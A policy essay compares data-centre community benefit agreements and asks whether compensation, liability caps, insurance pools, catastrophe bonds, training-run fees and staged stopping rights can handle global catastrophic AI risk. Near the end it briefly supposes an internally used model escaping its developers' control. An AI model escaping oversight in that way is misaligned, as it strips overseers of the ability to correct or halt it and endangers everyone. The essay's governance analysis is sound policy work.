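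The Annenberg Public Policy Center found only 49% opposed in a poll that ended the same month. Gallup's question was specifically about AI, which may explain the difference. By July, Annenberg's figure had risen to 61%.

Estimates of what this opposition has stopped also differ. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts at least $260 billion of cancelled investment by the end of September, about half of it in the third quarter. Relae, another tracker, counted 16 projects worth $64 billion in that quarter, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Heatmap's total is probably the best available, but it may still be too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Other projects have been delayed rather than cancelled. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that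 opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. Its count for the next quarter was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Some of these developers will build elsewhere, so not all of this investment is lost.

Voters have been just as hostile. On 3 November 2026, all but one of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states went against the industry, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). But construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it, as Fortune (2026) reported.

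### Ten agreements and their price

Host agreements for data centres are hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, started with blog posts from Brookings and Columbia University that mentioned negotiations, searched local news for signs of a contract, and filed public records requests where a city had not published one. By the summer of 2026 it had found eight, according to its *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*. Its later report, *Before Breaking Ground*, compares ten.

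The federation describes all ten agreements as executed, but its notes on St. Louis refer to a final agreement still to come, and for Warrenton, Missouri, it worked from a cost-benefit analysis. In every case a city or county government negotiated with the developer, and no residents' group was a party.

| Host | What the developer pays | What the host gives |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | Exemption from new zoning rules |
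| Frederick County, Maryland | Over $110 million | Zoning rules frozen during construction |
| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million | 75% off most equipment tax for 15 years |
| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | 75% to 100% off equipment tax for 25 years |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | 70% property tax rebate for 20 years |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | No tax relief |
| Marysville, Ohio | About $1.2 million a year | No property tax on each new building for 15 years |
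| Pima County, Arizona | Sums at the developer's discretion | No tax relief mentioned |
| El Paso, Texas | No community payment listed | 80% city property tax rebate |
| DeKalb, Illinois | No community payment listed | Half the city's electricity tax for 20 years |

These contracts are mainly about money. Nine of the ten deal with taxes, but only seven cover water or energy use, five cover noise and two cover electronic waste. The terms on these burdens also vary in strength. Frederick County's developer accepted a limit of 55 decibels at the edge of the site, where zoning rules would have allowed 70. Pima County's developer agreed to cool its buildings with air, which saves a great deal of water in a desert. DeKalb's developer has no limit on its energy use, and its commitment to clean energy is optional.

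### Lancaster's $20 million

The best-known agreement covers the Lancaster AI Hub, three large data centres on two campuses in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. It provides $20 million, half for an economic development fund and half for the city's clean energy fund. Affiliates of the developer Chirisa Technology Parks own the hub, and its first tenant is CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

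Under the November 2025 draft of the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), the owners pay in instalments of $2.5 million, tied only to the financing and opening of the two buildings on the eastern campus. The western campus, which would have the largest single building at about a million square feet, triggers no payment to either fund unless it falls short on clean energy. The contributions average $1 million a year over the agreement's 20 years. The total is about a third of one per cent of the $6 billion that CoreWeave has committed to the project, according to Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026).

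The limits on local burdens make the agreement worth more than its payments suggest. According to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*, each campus may use at most 20,000 gallons of city water a day, whereas the previous user of the site took 100,000 to 125,000. Neither campus may raise noise at nearby homes above the level engineers measure before construction.

The owners must obtain all their electricity from clean sources, but they can meet this requirement by buying renewable energy credits, which do not require the power itself to come from a clean plant. An owner who shows a ten-year contract before opening satisfies the clause for all 20 years. One who can show only 80% clean energy pays the city $2.5 million on the eastern campus or $5 million on the western one and owes nothing further, so the clause works more like a charge for using dirtier power than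 a ban on it.

Lancaster can enforce the payments more easily than most hosts in the mining agreements could. The owners must provide a $20 million letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) or, if the city accepts it, a guarantee from a company worth at least $100 million. If an owner misses an instalment, the city can collect from the bank without suing. For other breaches, the city must give the owner 30 to 60 days to fix the problem before asking a court for an order, which could stop operations. Residents can't enforce the agreement themselves, because the draft rules out enforcement by third parties.

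In return, Lancaster exempted the project from the data centre zoning rules it was preparing. The western campus keeps this exemption only if its owner submits plans within two years. The city had little left to withhold by then, since its zoning officer had advised in February 2025 that the data centres were a permitted use and the first demolition permit dated from June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* blames this late start for the agreement's gaps, including the lack of hiring targets, air monitoring and an independent residents' board.

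### Festus and its tax relief

Festus, a small city in Missouri, negotiated a larger sum. The developers will pay $3 million a year for five years and $5 million a year for the next five, a total of $40 million, plus $5 million for a new fire station. They will also pay for the roads, water pipes and sewers the project needs. Owners of certain homes within 1,000 feet can sell through a buyout programme that stays open until three years after the city permits occupancy. Few other terms in the ten agreements specifically benefit the nearest neighbours.

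All of the payments depend on the developers receiving relief from the tax on their equipment. The developers pay none of this tax for the first five years, 5% of it for the next ten, and 25% for the ten after that. They still pay the tax on land and buildings.

If the full equipment tax were the same every year, the relief would be worth 5 years of tax in the first period, 9.5 in the second and 7.5 in the third, or 22 years' worth in total. The $45 million covers that loss only if the full tax would have been less than about $2 million a year. Servers are expensive and companies replace them every few years, so the full tax on a large data centre could be many times higher. This calculation does not account for timing, which favours the city because the payments come early, and it holds only if the developers would have built in Festus without the relief.

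Festus got little else. The limits on noise and light are the ones already in the city code. The developers have no ongoing duty to report their water or energy use, so residents would find it hard to check whether the project matches what the developers described. The parties must meet and then try non-binding mediation before taking a dispute to court, and both have waived jury trials and several kinds of damages.

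| | Lancaster | Festus |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | $20 million | $45 million |
| Tax relief from the city | None | Equipment tax, for 25 years |
| Security for payment | Letter of credit or guarantee | None listed |
| Water limit | 20,000 gallons a day per campus | Left to a later plan |
| Regular public reporting | Clean energy, every April | None |
| Strongest remedy | Court order to stop operations | Termination or a lawsuit for limited damages |

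Festus got more than twice as much money, but Lancaster probably has the better deal, since it gave up no city tax and can check and enforce more of what it was promised.

### Do the tax breaks outweigh the benefits?

Cedar Rapids expects the data centre to generate up to $1 billion in property tax and will rebate an estimated $529 million of it. The rebate is about 29 times the $18 million that goes to the community fund.

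Whether the rebate was foolish depends on what the company would have done without it. If it would have built there anyway, the city gave up $529 million in return for $18 million. If it would have gone to another state, the city may be up to $489 million better off, counting the tax it keeps. One local official told the Federation of American Scientists that incentives are necessary to attract data centres. But developers in Lancaster and St. Louis agreed to pay without any tax relief from the city, which suggests some places give away more than they need to.

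States also offer tax relief, which host communities can't bargain over. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research estimating that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres costs close to $3.3 billion. Virginia forgoes nearly $1 billion a year in state and local revenue.

The jobs do not make up for the subsidies. A finished data centre employs 157 permanent workers on average, and subsidies have averaged $1.4 million to $2.1 million per permanent job. El Paso's tax relief for the first phase of its data centre is worth about $110 million, and the developer has to maintain only 50 jobs to keep it, which works out to $2.2 million per job. Construction brings many more jobs, but they end when the building opens.

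Brookings advises cities to tie tax relief to the number of jobs or the tax revenue a project produces, and to charge an exit fee if it closes early. St. Louis has a version of the revenue condition. The World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* reports that from 2029 the city will compare the tax the data centre generates with the yearly projections in the agreement, and that the developer will owe $15,000 for every $100,000 of shortfall. This covers only 15% of any shortfall, but it gives the developer some reason to object if the projections are too optimistic.

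### Secrecy and who speaks for residents

Developers often ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before talks begin. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with data centres have signed them, and residents there may get only a few weeks' notice of a project. Most of the contracts the Federation of American Scientists found were public, but residents could read them only after negotiations ended. Brookings opposes any nondisclosure agreements. The World Resources Institute would allow narrow, temporary ones for matters such as early land prices, but would always make data on water and energy use public. The institute's rule seems sufficient, since residents have no obvious need to know what a company first offered for land.

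Lancaster had a milder form of the same problem. The community group Lancaster Stands Up received the agreement only two days before the council voted, according to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development*. The owners have two of the six seats on the committee that decides how to spend the economic development money, and no seat is reserved for a resident.

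A residents' coalition can sign its own agreement with a developer, but it may not speak for the town either. The federation advises coalitions to leave out people who would oppose the project on any terms and those who would support it without an agreement. This makes bargaining easier, but nearly half of Americans strongly oppose a local data centre, so the coalition may exclude a large part of the community it signs for. The World Resources Institute proposes an elected residents' board that would negotiate alongside the city and the developer. An election would settle who represents residents, but a fair process has to allow for opponents winning and refusing to sign.

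Advisers broadly agree on the contract itself but differ on Lancaster's noise clause. Columbia's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, which examined Lancaster's terms, recommends measurable standards in place of phrases such as "where feasible". It notes that Lancaster has no decibel limit and that each campus could meet its noise limit while the two together exceed it. The World Resources Institute cites the same clause as a model. Both views have merit. A limit based on existing noise may be stricter than a fixed number, but a neighbour could check a fixed number with a cheap meter. Lancaster can also ask for a new noise test after a complaint only once every two years.

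The institute also recommends that the parent company sign the agreement, since a developer may create a separate company for each project, and the contract could become worthless if that company went bankrupt. It also recommends money in escrow before construction, independent monitors and daily fines. Columbia's centre points out that smaller places may still lack the staff and lawyers to use these powers. Many older host agreements had the same weakness.

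### Company pledges and new rules

Companies also make promises directly to host communities. Brookings reports that one unnamed firm has pledged not to ask for lower property taxes where it builds. Microsoft has promised to run its data centres in West Des Moines, Iowa, entirely on renewable energy. Amazon has promised 1,100 new jobs in northern Indiana, and Meta has promised a yearly report on its water and electricity use in El Paso. A pledge on property tax would remove the largest cost that critics identify. But a company can later drop a pledge that isn't written into a contract, as Shell could with its Good Neighbor Initiative in Norco.

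Governments have begun to set terms by law instead. Of the 42 local measures that the Federation of American Scientists tracked, 33 dated from 2026. These measures usually start with a pause, and then the council classifies data centres as industry and requires a special permit. In June, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban. In July, New York's governor ordered the first statewide moratorium on permits for new data centres. Port Washington, Wisconsin, now requires a public vote before the city offers a developer any tax incentive. By September, state and local governments from Alaska to Florida were acting before developers had proposed specific projects, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). After the November elections, some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives called for a national moratorium.

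Since 2025, Memphis has reserved 25% of the property tax from AI data centres for public projects within five miles of them. How much people benefit therefore depends partly on how close they live, and they do not have to negotiate for the money.

Such rules can strengthen a host's position, because a developer has more reason to offer good terms to a town that can refuse. They can also make an agreement less necessary if they already limit noise and water use. Some state laws weaken the host's position. Texas prevents local governments from requiring benefit agreements, and Tennessee bars them from making one a condition of state incentives or tax breaks.

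### No clause on the models

None of the ten agreements appears to contain a term about the AI models that companies train or run in the buildings. Lancaster's draft doesn't require safety testing or the reporting of AI incidents, and it gives no right to halt work because of what a model does. The federation's comparison groups the terms of all ten agreements under 15 headings, from taxes to eminent domain, and none of the headings or terms concerns models. The comparison is a summary and could omit a minor clause, but probably not one that gave a city power over AI development.

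The closest provisions are these.

| Host | Closest provision |
|---|---|
| Lancaster | Notice to the city after emergencies that the owners must report to other agencies |
| El Paso | One escorted inspection a year |
| St. Louis | Yearly reports on electricity, water and waste heat |
| Cedar Rapids | Yearly certificate of jobs and wages |
| Pima County | Yearly certificate on renewable energy |
| Marysville | Financial records kept for seven years |
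| Warrenton | A minimum number of jobs |
| Frederick County | Reports on the cooling-water system |
| Festus | None |
| DeKalb | None, and building plans are confidential |

Lancaster's emergency clause suits a fire or a fuel spill. It might cover a serious AI incident if some law required the owners to notify a government agency, but the city would find out after the agency and could not act on the information. The city can seek a shutdown only when an owner breaks the agreement, and the agreement contains no promises about what the computers do.

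Some terms would make it harder for a host to intervene. In Frederick County, any new county rule that restricts how the developer uses the site automatically breaches the agreement. DeKalb's later ordinances do not apply to its data centre unless the developer accepts them. In Marysville, the developer may have to repay up to three years of tax relief if it stops operating for more than a year. This protects the city from an empty building but would also penalise a long pause for safety reasons.

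The gap is understandable. Lancaster's agreement binds companies that own buildings and may know little about what CoreWeave's customers run there. This does not explain the gap in El Paso, where the developer, Meta, trains its own models. City officials also have no particular expertise in AI, and most residents who object to data centres do so because of water, electricity and noise. Unlike those burdens, catastrophic AI risk is no greater for the neighbours than for anyone else, so a city bargaining for its own residents has little reason to use its leverage on it.

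In its advice to host communities, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that agreements could include provisions on "AI operations" and on how companies obtain their data. It says such provisions are "not as common yet" and gives no example of one.

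## Can the model be extended to a risk that falls on everyone?

The theory behind host community agreements would be little help to a city that wanted a clause about AI models in its data-centre agreement. The theory assumes a facility that benefits many people a little and harms a few people a lot, so the agreement transfers some of the gain to those few. With catastrophic AI risk, the payment would still go to one town, but the harm would spread across the world.

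### The siting problem in reverse

Suppose a developer wants to build a data centre and train a new model there, and the model carries a small chance of global catastrophe. The expected harm (the size of the disaster multiplied by its probability) is $820 billion, spread evenly over 8.2 billion people, or $100 each. The developer would gain $50 billion. It offers $5 million to the host town of 10,000 people, whose share of the expected harm is $1 million, and the town accepts.

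| | Money gained | Expected harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town | $5 million | $1 million | +$4 million |
| The developer | $49.995 billion | – | +$49.995 billion |
| Everyone else | $0 | $819.999 billion | −$819.999 billion |
| The world | $50 billion | $820 billion | −$770 billion |

Both parties to the agreement gain, but the world loses $770 billion. A town's consent to a landfill is fair evidence that the project is worth building, because the town bears most of the harm and has put a price on it. Here the town bears one part in 820,000 of the harm, so its consent is almost no evidence of that.

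The figures are invented, but $100 a person is not an extreme assumption. If a life is worth $1 million, it corresponds to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) reports that the median respondent in a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%, which would be $50,000 a person at the same value of a life. The survey asked about AI in general, though, and METR judged the risk from one company's July models to be low, so the right figure for a single project could be well above or below $100. The example also leaves out gains to the model's users, which would have to exceed $770 billion, or about $94 for every person alive, to make the project worthwhile.

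Olson's argument about small and large groups leads to the opposite conclusion here. Each neighbour of a waste plant may have thousands of dollars at stake and will fight it, so the region ends up with too few plants. In this example, each person who loses has $100 at stake and the developer has $50 billion, so building too much is the more likely mistake.

A town that worried only about the catastrophe would still gain little by refusing. If the developer then built in the next town, the first would bear the same $1 million of expected harm and forgo the $5 million. Refusing would spare it the noise and lorries but not the larger risk. Because towns compete, a developer has no reason to pay any of them for catastrophic risk. Towns could slow AI development if enough of them refused at once, but no single town can count on the others to refuse.

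### Paying everyone

The obvious fix is to pay the whole exposed population, but this depends on someone forcing the developer to make the offer. Full compensation in the example would cost $820 billion, more than 16 times the developer's gain, so the developer would drop the project. That would be the right result, and it is what O'Hare and colleagues wanted from compensation.

Actual offers to host communities have been far higher than $100 a person. Wolfenschiessen's came to $4,687 a year for each family. At that rate, paying the world's two billion or so households would cost about $9.4 trillion a year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, cites a projection that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Even if they spend twice that, the payments to households would cost more than ten times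 as much.

A Swiss price is a poor guide to what families elsewhere would accept. But paying each household the least it would accept would give the smallest sums to the poorest people, who face the same chance of dying as everyone else. Bullard's objection to host payments would then apply on a global scale.

Compensation for a global risk would also have to be funded differently. A landfill levy works because the people who pay it live outside the exposed area. Nobody lives outside the reach of a global catastrophe, so collecting $100 from everyone and paying $100 to everyone would change nothing. Only the developer's owners and people who gain unusually large benefits from AI could fund a real transfer, and they are exposed too.

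Shell's buyout in Norco let residents move away from the hazard, but no amount of money would let people move away from a risk that falls on everyone. House prices fall near a landfill, which gives negotiators a rough measure of the harm. The risk of a global catastrophe does not vary with a house's location, so negotiators cannot use house prices to measure the harm in the same way.

No council or government can accept the risk on everyone's behalf. Even in one Swiss canton, disputes over who counted as the host were hard to settle. If each of the United Nations' 193 member states were 90% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree would be less than one in 600 million. A worldwide majority vote would be easier to win, but it would let some people accept a risk of death for others, including children and people not yet born.

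The timing of compensation also matters. *Hazard Compensation and Incentive Systems*, a National Academies Press chapter, distinguishes what people do in anticipation of a disaster from what happens after it. A town might demand taxes or cheaper electricity before it accepts a dangerous plant, or people might rely on relief afterwards. Relief requires survivors to pay and receive it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that even governments are "judgment-proof" against existential risks, meaning they could not pay what they owed. People could at least spend $100 paid to them beforehand, but it would not make them any safer.

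### If everyone shared the gains

The best case for extending the model involves no compensation. When a town builds its own sewage works, the same people bear the burden and get the benefit, so the town has no need to compensate them. AI might come to work the same way. In the example, if it brought every person $120 worth of better medicine and cheaper services, each would be $20 better off despite the $100 of expected harm. Trout and colleagues make a related point when they warn that failing to develop highly capable AI would also do great harm. Some of them work for AI companies or insurers, but the point is fair, because people could die of diseases that AI might have cured.

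Whether everyone would gain depends on who can use the technology and what it costs them. The risk falls on a village without reliable electricity as much as on San Francisco, but the village may not get the services. Tran (2026), comparing compensation schemes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether governments should spend public money to underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly produce a public good.

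A gain of $20 each would also not show that the project was the best one available. A fast programme might bring each person $120 of benefits and $100 of expected harm, while a slower, more careful one might bring $90 of benefits and $10 of expected harm. The slower programme would leave each person $80 better off instead of $20, but a public that heard only about the fast one might reasonably accept it. Widely shared gains are therefore an argument for developing AI, but they do not settle how fast or how safely to do it.

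Frey and colleagues give another reason to expect acceptance. They extend the compensation cycle, in which an offer of money first lowers support and later raises it, from waste sites to new technologies. People may object to a technology on moral grounds at first, but as they use it in their private lives, their moral views shift in its favour.

The prediction that public support will fall and then rise is plausible, but recent polls do not yet show the rise. Opposition to local data centres was still growing in the Annenberg polls of mid-2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a poll for the newsletter Transformer late in the year found that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Neither result refutes the theory, which predicts early resistance, but the theory is hard to refute with any poll because it does not say when support will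 fall or rise.

Even if the prediction comes true, it would not justify the risk, just as the townspeople's eventual acceptance of their bargain in Dürrenmatt's play did not justify the killing. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for three years learns a lot about how often it makes mistakes but almost nothing about a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Their use does not show that they accept that chance, either. Suppose using AI is worth $50 to each person, while the industry imposes $100 of expected harm on each person, whether or not they use it. Each person gains by using AI, because abstaining would not noticeably lower the risk, but everyone ends up $50 worse off than they would be without the industry.

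### Settling liability before the harm

Having to pay for harm gives a developer a reason to reduce it, even when the harm is global and no matter who receives the money. A host agreement creates this incentive by fixing the terms before construction. For AI, the closest equivalent is a liability law that companies know about before they train a model.

The main precedent is the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which settled in advance who would pay for a nuclear reactor accident. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed adapting this approach to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, or whether they involve weapons or critical infrastructure.

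Trout proposes strict liability for AI developers, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not the many firms that use its models, and limited, so claims could not exceed a fixed cap. Exclusivity and the cap make the risk easier to insure, and Trout would make insurance compulsory.

A company can never pay more than it has, so a liability cap backed by insurance can leave victims with more money than unlimited liability would. Suppose a developer worth $60 billion causes $300 billion of damage. Without insurance, its victims can recover at most $60 billion. With a cap of $100 billion and insurance up to that amount, they recover $100 billion. Either way, most of the harm goes uncompensated. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about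 nuclear power, where the cap limits what victims can claim but not the harm.

Trout's reason for a cap is weaker when the risk is global. Trout argues that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. For a nuclear plant, doing less might mean losing useful electricity. In the example of the town and the developer, the world would be better off if the developer did less, because the project costs far more than it brings in.

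The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a different remedy, in which courts would add punitive damages for near misses, small accidents that could easily have been disasters. If a model caused $10 million of damage and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion, the developer would owe another $100 million. Companies would then pay for extreme risks while the people at risk are still alive to be compensated. Trout objects that courts would have to guess the probabilities and that companies might find it cheaper to hire good lawyers than to improve safety. The second objection is less persuasive, because companies can hire lawyers under any liability rule, though they would have less to argue about under strict liability.

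Existing law gives companies some reason for care. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case over a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly lacked one, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. An AI company might likewise be negligent even if its competitors were just as careless. But victims would have to prove what the company should have done, which is hard when the company controls most of the evidence.

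Two proposals in the US Congress would make it easier to sue AI developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties do so. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from three other members of the House, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Third parties matter here because most of the people exposed to a catastrophe have no contract with the company that causes it.

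People exposed to AI risk may live in a different country from the developer. Tran points out that debates about AI liability mostly stay within national law, although the harms cross borders. When an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, even that small dispute raised questions about which country's courts and laws applied. A US liability law would probably help Americans most, but about 96% of the people exposed live outside the US.

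### Money that exists before the disaster

Lancaster's developers had to provide a letter of credit so that the city would not later depend on their goodwill or solvency. Several proposals would do something similar for AI catastrophes.

Friedman proposes a liability pool. If one AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other leading developers would cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more. A formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue could estimate each company's riskiness. If a company caused $300 billion of damage and could pay only $100 billion, a competitor with a quarter of the other developers' combined risk would owe $50 billion of the remaining $200 billion. The company at fault would normally have to exhaust its own money first, so each company would still have a strong reason to be careful.

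The pool would also give companies a reason to watch one another. American nuclear operators already inspect each other's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute once warned a utility that did not act, so it shared the warnings with the utility's board and regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs, according to Trout's paper on the nuclear precedent. AI companies know more about each other's methods than most outsiders do, so they might be good inspectors. But they are also rivals, and they might exaggerate each other's failings or agree to overlook them.

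The companies in a liability pool only promise to contribute, and a large AI disaster would probably cut the value of every AI company just when the pool needed their money. A mutual insurer, which its customers own and fund, would collect premiums beforehand. Trout and colleagues favour one for the leading AI companies, modelled on the mutual that insures American nuclear plants.

Catastrophe bonds do the most to secure money in advance. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that investors put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The AI developer would pay the investors 10% to 14% interest a year, with lower rates for companies that score better on an independent safety index. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the entity would pay out the money and the investors would lose it.

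If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support only $500 million of cover at 10% interest, or about $350 million at 14%. The proposal's supporters think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

| | Size | Type |
|---|---|---|
| First AI catastrophe bonds | $0.35–0.5 billion | Money available |
| AI catastrophe bonds after growth | $3–5 billion | Money available |
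| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | About $10 billion | Loss |
| US nuclear insurance, from insurers and industry | About $13.5 billion | Money available |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | About $125 billion | Loss |
| Covid-19 pandemic, United States only | About $16 trillion | Loss |

Under the nuclear scheme, insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government takes on the rest. Although the scheme was built up over decades, insurers and the industry together could pay for less than a thousandth of the American cost of Covid-19. A similar arrangement for AI would leave taxpayers with nearly all of the cost of a very large disaster, though they would probably bear that cost anyway. Trout and colleagues argue that a government can at least demand something in return for its promise to cover the rest, such as security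 standards, openness or a yearly payment.

Bond prices would also provide almost no information about the risk of human extinction. Investors have no reason to charge extra for it, since they would not be alive to miss their money. Supporters of the bonds think a lack of buyers would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers assume, and this could work to some extent for a major cyberattack.

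The AI insurance market that has emerged since Trout's 2024 papers is still far from covering catastrophes. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that some insurers now exclude AI from their policies, while start-ups offer cover for ordinary failures. OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough insurance even for lawsuits over much smaller harms. Trout now works for one of the insurance start-ups, although the research came first.

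The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages safety. Trout agrees that insurance could fail without help from policy, but argues that insurers handle rare disasters well when they know they are covering them. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of running a reactor, which was roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. This is encouraging about insurers, but it also shows that official estimates of catastrophic risk can be wrong by a factor of 50.

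### A fee for the risk or a share of the profits

Giving the public a share of AI profits would resemble the royalties that mining companies pay Indigenous groups. It would be a reasonable way to spread the gains but would compensate people for very little of the risk. In the worked example, a 20% share of the developer's $50 billion profit would come to about $1.22 for each person in the world, against $100 of expected harm per person. A 20% share would cover the harm only if the profit were $4.1 trillion.

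Sharing AI profits could also weaken oversight. A government that relied on them would lose money whenever it delayed a dangerous model, much as a town paid by the tonne loses money when it limits how much waste a landfill accepts. Companies would pay the same share on a safe model as on an equally profitable dangerous one, so the payment would give them no reason to prefer the safe one.

Trout's paper on uninsurable risks instead proposes that a developer pay the government a fee before each large training run. The fee would rise with the computing power used and the estimated risk. In the example, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $820 billion, and the developer would cancel the run. But suppose that spending $5 billion on safeguards would cut the risk by 95%.

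| | Fee | Developer's result | World's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the town only | None | About +$50 billion | −$770 billion |
| Full fee, no new safeguards | $820 billion | Project cancelled | $0 |
| Full fee, $5 billion of safeguards | $41 billion | +$4 billion | +$4 billion |

Unlike the payment to the town, the fee makes the safeguards worth buying. But it would go to a government rather than to the people at risk, so it would do nothing to obtain their consent.

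It also depends on a good estimate of the risk. If the estimate were 20 times too low, the fee without safeguards would be only $41 billion, so the developer would go ahead and the world would lose $770 billion. The government's estimate for nuclear reactors was off by more than a factor of 20.

Trout proposes surveying experts every year, including those at the companies, and rewarding them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives their own estimate and predicts what others will say. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts say the risk is above 1 in 1,000 but the group expected only 15% to say so, that answer scores well. In theory, experts then do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. Companies would still have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's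 answers when setting its own fee.

The method can reward honesty, but it can't produce knowledge that nobody has. Cotra warns that the field cannot yet confidently bound the risk of losing control, and her warning also applies to a survey of the field's experts. A sensible government would probably charge more when the experts disagreed widely, as insurers do when they are uncertain.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research through quadratic funding, which rewards projects that many contributors support. Under the usual formula, a project would receive $16 million in total if four companies each gave it $1 million, but only $4 million if a single company gave it $4 million. This favours research that helps the whole industry, although companies could cheat by secretly funding each other's projects.

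### Experts who do not work for the developer

Sweden's nuclear waste fund paid for the candidate municipalities' own experts. The nuclear companies financed the fund but did not choose the experts. This arrangement is easy to apply to AI, because independent advice is as useful to a government as to a town.

Current practice in the United States is closer to the opposite. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House task force on advanced AI has given the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor whom a company selects and pays has a reason to keep that company happy. If developers instead paid a levy that a public body used to hire the auditors, this would fix the problem at little extra cost.

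Three bills in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | Who tests the models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before a company can release an advanced model |
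| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the legislation that became the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is the Act's only Republican backer, and the other two bills have none.

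Residents also need to be able to check for themselves. People near the Madison landfill could count lorries, but nobody outside an AI company can watch a model in training. Laws in California, New York and Illinois partly make up for this by requiring transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These requirements are closer to the monitoring terms of a host agreement than anything in the ten data-centre agreements. But a reporting law mostly reveals what a company has noticed and admits, so a public right to information works best alongside inspectors who can look for themselves.

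### A right to stop at each stage

Finland approved its repository in stages, from the municipal vote in 2000 to the operating licence in 2026, and could have refused at several points. An AI company also works in stages, first training a model, then using it internally and then releasing it. A right to stop the process is useful only if it can be used before the stage that creates the danger.

The obvious time to make an agreement about a landfill is before it opens. For AI, waiting until release may be too late. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own research, where regulators cannot see them. If a model escaped its developers' control during that time, it would do so before any decision about release. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well as before release, whereas the MONITOR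 Act's approval requirement applies to release. Trout's fee would be due even earlier, before training.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.

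That delay is more serious for AI than for a repository. Posiva spent more than 20 years building its tunnels, and the rock did not change while it worked. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, it would grow more than 20-fold in 18 months. Standards that Congress wrote for today's models could be out of date before anyone had to follow them, so the emergency power may be the most valuable part of the bill.

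Companies are also trying to shape the right to stop. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim thought the bill might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. Developers should have a voice in such a law because they understand the technology, but a developer that writes the terms on which others may refuse its technology has a conflict of interest.

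Local agreements could also discourage safety pauses, as Marysville's penalty for long shutdowns might. Exempting such pauses from the penalty would cost the city little and remove a reason to keep running a model that the government wanted to halt.

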